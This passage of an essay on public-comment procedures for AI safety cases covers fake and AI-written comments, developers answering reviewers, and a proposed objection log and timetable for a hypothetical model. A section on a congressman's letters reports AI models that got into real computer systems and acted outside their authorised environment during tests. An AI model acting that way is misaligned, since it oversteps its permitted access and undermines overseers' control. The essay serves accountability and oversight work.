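| "A filter that might fail once in 100 attempts isn't good enough when my family could die." | How much risk is acceptable | The name of whoever set the limit, their reasons, and how somebody could get it changed |

More test results would not answer the third objection, because the objector may already accept the risk estimate. A virologist can estimate the risk better than other people can, but has no special authority over how much of it they should have to bear. When someone rejects a risk because they misread a number, the company should correct the misreading and ask whether they still object.

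### Campaigns, AI-written comments and organised groups

Public comment systems can attract millions of submissions, many of them fake. In 2017, American regulators received more than 22 million comments on a plan to repeal rules requiring equal treatment of internet traffic. New York's attorney general later found that nearly 18 million were fake. The broadband industry had paid for about 8.5 million of these in support of the repeal, and a college student had generated 7.7 million opposing it.

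AI makes fake public comments harder to recognise. In 2019 a Harvard student, Max Weiss, used GPT-2, an early language model, to write 1,001 comments on a proposed change to Idaho's public health insurance. They made up more than half of all the comments received. People who tried to tell them from human comments did no better than guessing. Weiss then withdrew them.

Even genuine comments can slow a decision down. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (Caputo, 2026) describes how changing one number in an American limit on fine particles in the air took three years and required officials to process 700,000 comments. Caputo thinks AI could help agencies sort comments and help the public question the resulting decisions.

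An AI developer can keep the work manageable by answering each distinct objection once, however many people raise it. A language model could group the submissions, and a person should then check a random sample of those it set aside as repeats. Suppose the model sets aside 10,000, and the person reads 300 of them without finding a new objection. By the rule of three, up to about 1% of the 10,000, or 100 submissions, might still contain one (at 95% confidence). The developer can decide whether to read more, but should publish this estimate either way.

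This approach also removes the need to work out who or what wrote a comment. The objection that 20 accounts get 100 attempts at the filter is equally good whether a person or a chatbot wrote it. The number of people who object matters more when the disagreement is about acceptable risk, but the number of comments is a poor guide to public opinion because commenters are unrepresentative and some are fake. A company that wants to know how many people reject a risk should commission a survey of a random sample.

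Organised groups are harder to deal with because their comments are often good. A trade association or campaign group can pay specialists to read a 186-page report, while a hospital cleaner has neither the time nor a reason to think anyone would listen. Rival companies might also use objections to delay a competitor. The developer should ask commenters to disclose who paid for their work, and publish whose objections led to changes. It should also pay some people who would otherwise never write in, such as laboratory technicians and hospital staff, to take part.

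### How AI developers answer now

Developers already answer some reviewers in public. When OpenAI released its gpt-oss models in August 2025, it included an appendix in the model card listing outside experts' recommendations on its safety testing. The appendix separates the recommendations OpenAI adopted from those it didn't, and gives reasons. Readers can therefore dispute a decision to reject a recommendation, but OpenAI chose the experts and could choose what to publish.

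Anthropic has revised reports after comments from METR and has published lists of the changes. But neither organization has to reply to a member of the public who finds an error.

Legislators have more influence but still can't be sure of getting an answer. On 10 August 2026, Representative Greg Casar of Texas sent Anthropic questions about incidents in which its models had got into real computer systems during tests. Anthropic replied two weeks later. Casar (2026) wrote back on 2 September that the company had withheld the logs he had asked for and had not fully answered most of the questions, including how many times in the past year a model in use at the company had acted outside the environment it was authorised to use. He gave Anthropic until 15 September to answer in full.

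Casar needed no technical training to ask whether Anthropic could now affirm that the three incidents it had found were the only ones. Anthropic had missed a fourth in its search.

Casar also objected to Anthropic's assurance that the safeguards on its public products would have prevented the behaviour, calling it "an assertion no one outside Anthropic can evaluate while you withhold the logs". The logs might describe weaknesses in other organisations' systems, which would justify removing parts of them but not leaving out the number of incidents.

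Because the questions were numbered, Casar could show which ones Anthropic had skipped. But a single member of Congress can't force a company to answer, and the British committee that asked about METR's redactions got a prompt reply that didn't include the missing evidence. An ordinary person who sent the same questions might have received no reply.

### A procedure for frequent releases

An environmental impact statement can take years, but a new AI model may replace the old one within six months. A developer can still follow most of the same steps if it takes comments on its safety argument, which changes more slowly than its models. Suppose the company behind Larch 3 needs a new safety case before its claim about dangerous viruses expires on 30 June 2027.

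| Date in 2027 | What the company does |
| --- | --- |
| 1 March | Publishes a two-page plan with the proposed claim, the ways harm could happen, the tests, and the options it is considering, including not releasing its next model |
| 22 March | Closes comments on the plan |
| 5 April | Publishes its answers and a revised plan, then starts the tests |
| 3 May | Publishes the draft safety case, the results and a one-page summary |
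| 24 May | Closes comments on the draft |
| 14 June | Publishes its answers, the final safety case and a decision record |
| 1 July | Begins relying on the new claim |

The comments in March are probably the most valuable, because people can still add a danger or improve a test before anyone has seen a score. The company can publish the plan without revealing much about an unreleased model. The company should state in the decision record which option it chose, why it rejected the others, and which objections it could not answer.

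The company may release smaller updates between these dates. For each one, it should publish a page showing whether the update meets the conditions of the existing safety case. If it does, the case still applies. If not, the company should publish the parts of the case that have changed and allow ten days for comments before a general release. It could release an urgent security fix first and take comments afterwards.

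People can also object at any other time. The company acknowledges each objection within two working days and answers within 30 days, or within three days if somebody describes a current danger. One executive, named in the safety case, signs every answer. The executive has the power to delay a release, and so can promise changes that a press officer couldn't. Somebody outside the company hears complaints about the answers and can mark an objection as unanswered, but can't overrule the executive.

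All of this goes into a public log:

| Objection | Answer | Change | Status |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 14. Someone with 20 accounts gets 100 attempts. If the filter fails once in 100, they would probably get through. | Correct. We had considered each account separately. | We now link accounts that share a payment card. New test due by 3 May. | Open until we publish the test |
| 15. We tested text questions but not photographs of failed cultures. | Correct. | 60 photographs added to the test plan. | Open until we publish the results |
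| 16. No company should decide this risk for everyone (1,140 copies of one letter and three other submissions). | Tests can't settle this. Our board set the limit, and its reasons are on page 9. | None. | Unresolved, and listed in the decision record |

The log should never contain a working method for getting past the filter. Anyone who finds one can send it to the company privately. The company can then log that it received a report, and publish a description after fixing the problem. Closed entries should stay in the log, with any response from the objector, so that journalists can check whether the same weakness comes up again.

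The company also needs to say in advance when it will reopen the case. The withdrawn environmental rules required an agency to supplement its statement if the project changed substantially or important new information appeared. Caputo proposes a similar "material-model-change trigger" for AI that government agencies use, so that the public gets a new say when an update effectively changes the rule an agency is applying. For Larch 3, any of these events could reopen the case:

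- the model gets a new tool, a new group of users or a weaker safeguard
- somebody gets past the filter for help with a dangerous virus
- the company discovers that a safeguard was not working, as Anthropic did with its contractors' filters
- a test result crosses a limit that the company set beforehand
- the named executive accepts that an objection defeats one of the claims

Within five working days, the company should put a notice at the top of the safety case and say what it is doing with the model in the meantime. It then has 30 days to repair the argument, narrow the claim or withdraw it. Without the five-day deadline, people might keep relying on a claim that the company already knows is doubtful.

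### What it would cost, and what it could not do

The staff would cost little for a frontier developer. If the company receives 1,000 distinct objections a year and spends an average of six hours on each, it needs 6,000 hours of work, or about four full-time employees. At $300,000 each, they would cost $1.2 million. Another $300,000 could cover the outside complaints person, the website and payments to participants. The total of $1.5 million is 0.3% of $500 million, the annual revenue above which California's heaviest duties apply. These are rough guesses, but even ten times as much would be affordable.

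The delay could cost the company far more. In the timetable above, six weeks pass between the test results and the decision, and a rival with no such procedure could release its model first. The company could reduce the loss by giving the model to a few partners during those weeks. It could also take comments only on claims about severe harm and leave routine product complaints to customer support. Some delay is unavoidable, though, because a company has much less reason to listen once it has released the model.

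A voluntary procedure also depends on the company's goodwill. The company could refuse to release evidence, give the named executive no real power, or shut down the log after an embarrassing month. The public could complain but could not get a court to compel an answer. The procedure would not bind competitors that never adopted it, and it could not settle how much risk society should accept.

A large developer could give its promise to answer objections some legal force by writing the procedure into the safety framework that California requires it to publish. If it then broke its own rules, it could be fined, though only the state could seek the fine. The framework would have to define what counts as an answer, since otherwise the developer could keep its promise by merely acknowledging each objection. An answer could be either a specific change or a reason, with evidence, for not making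 one.
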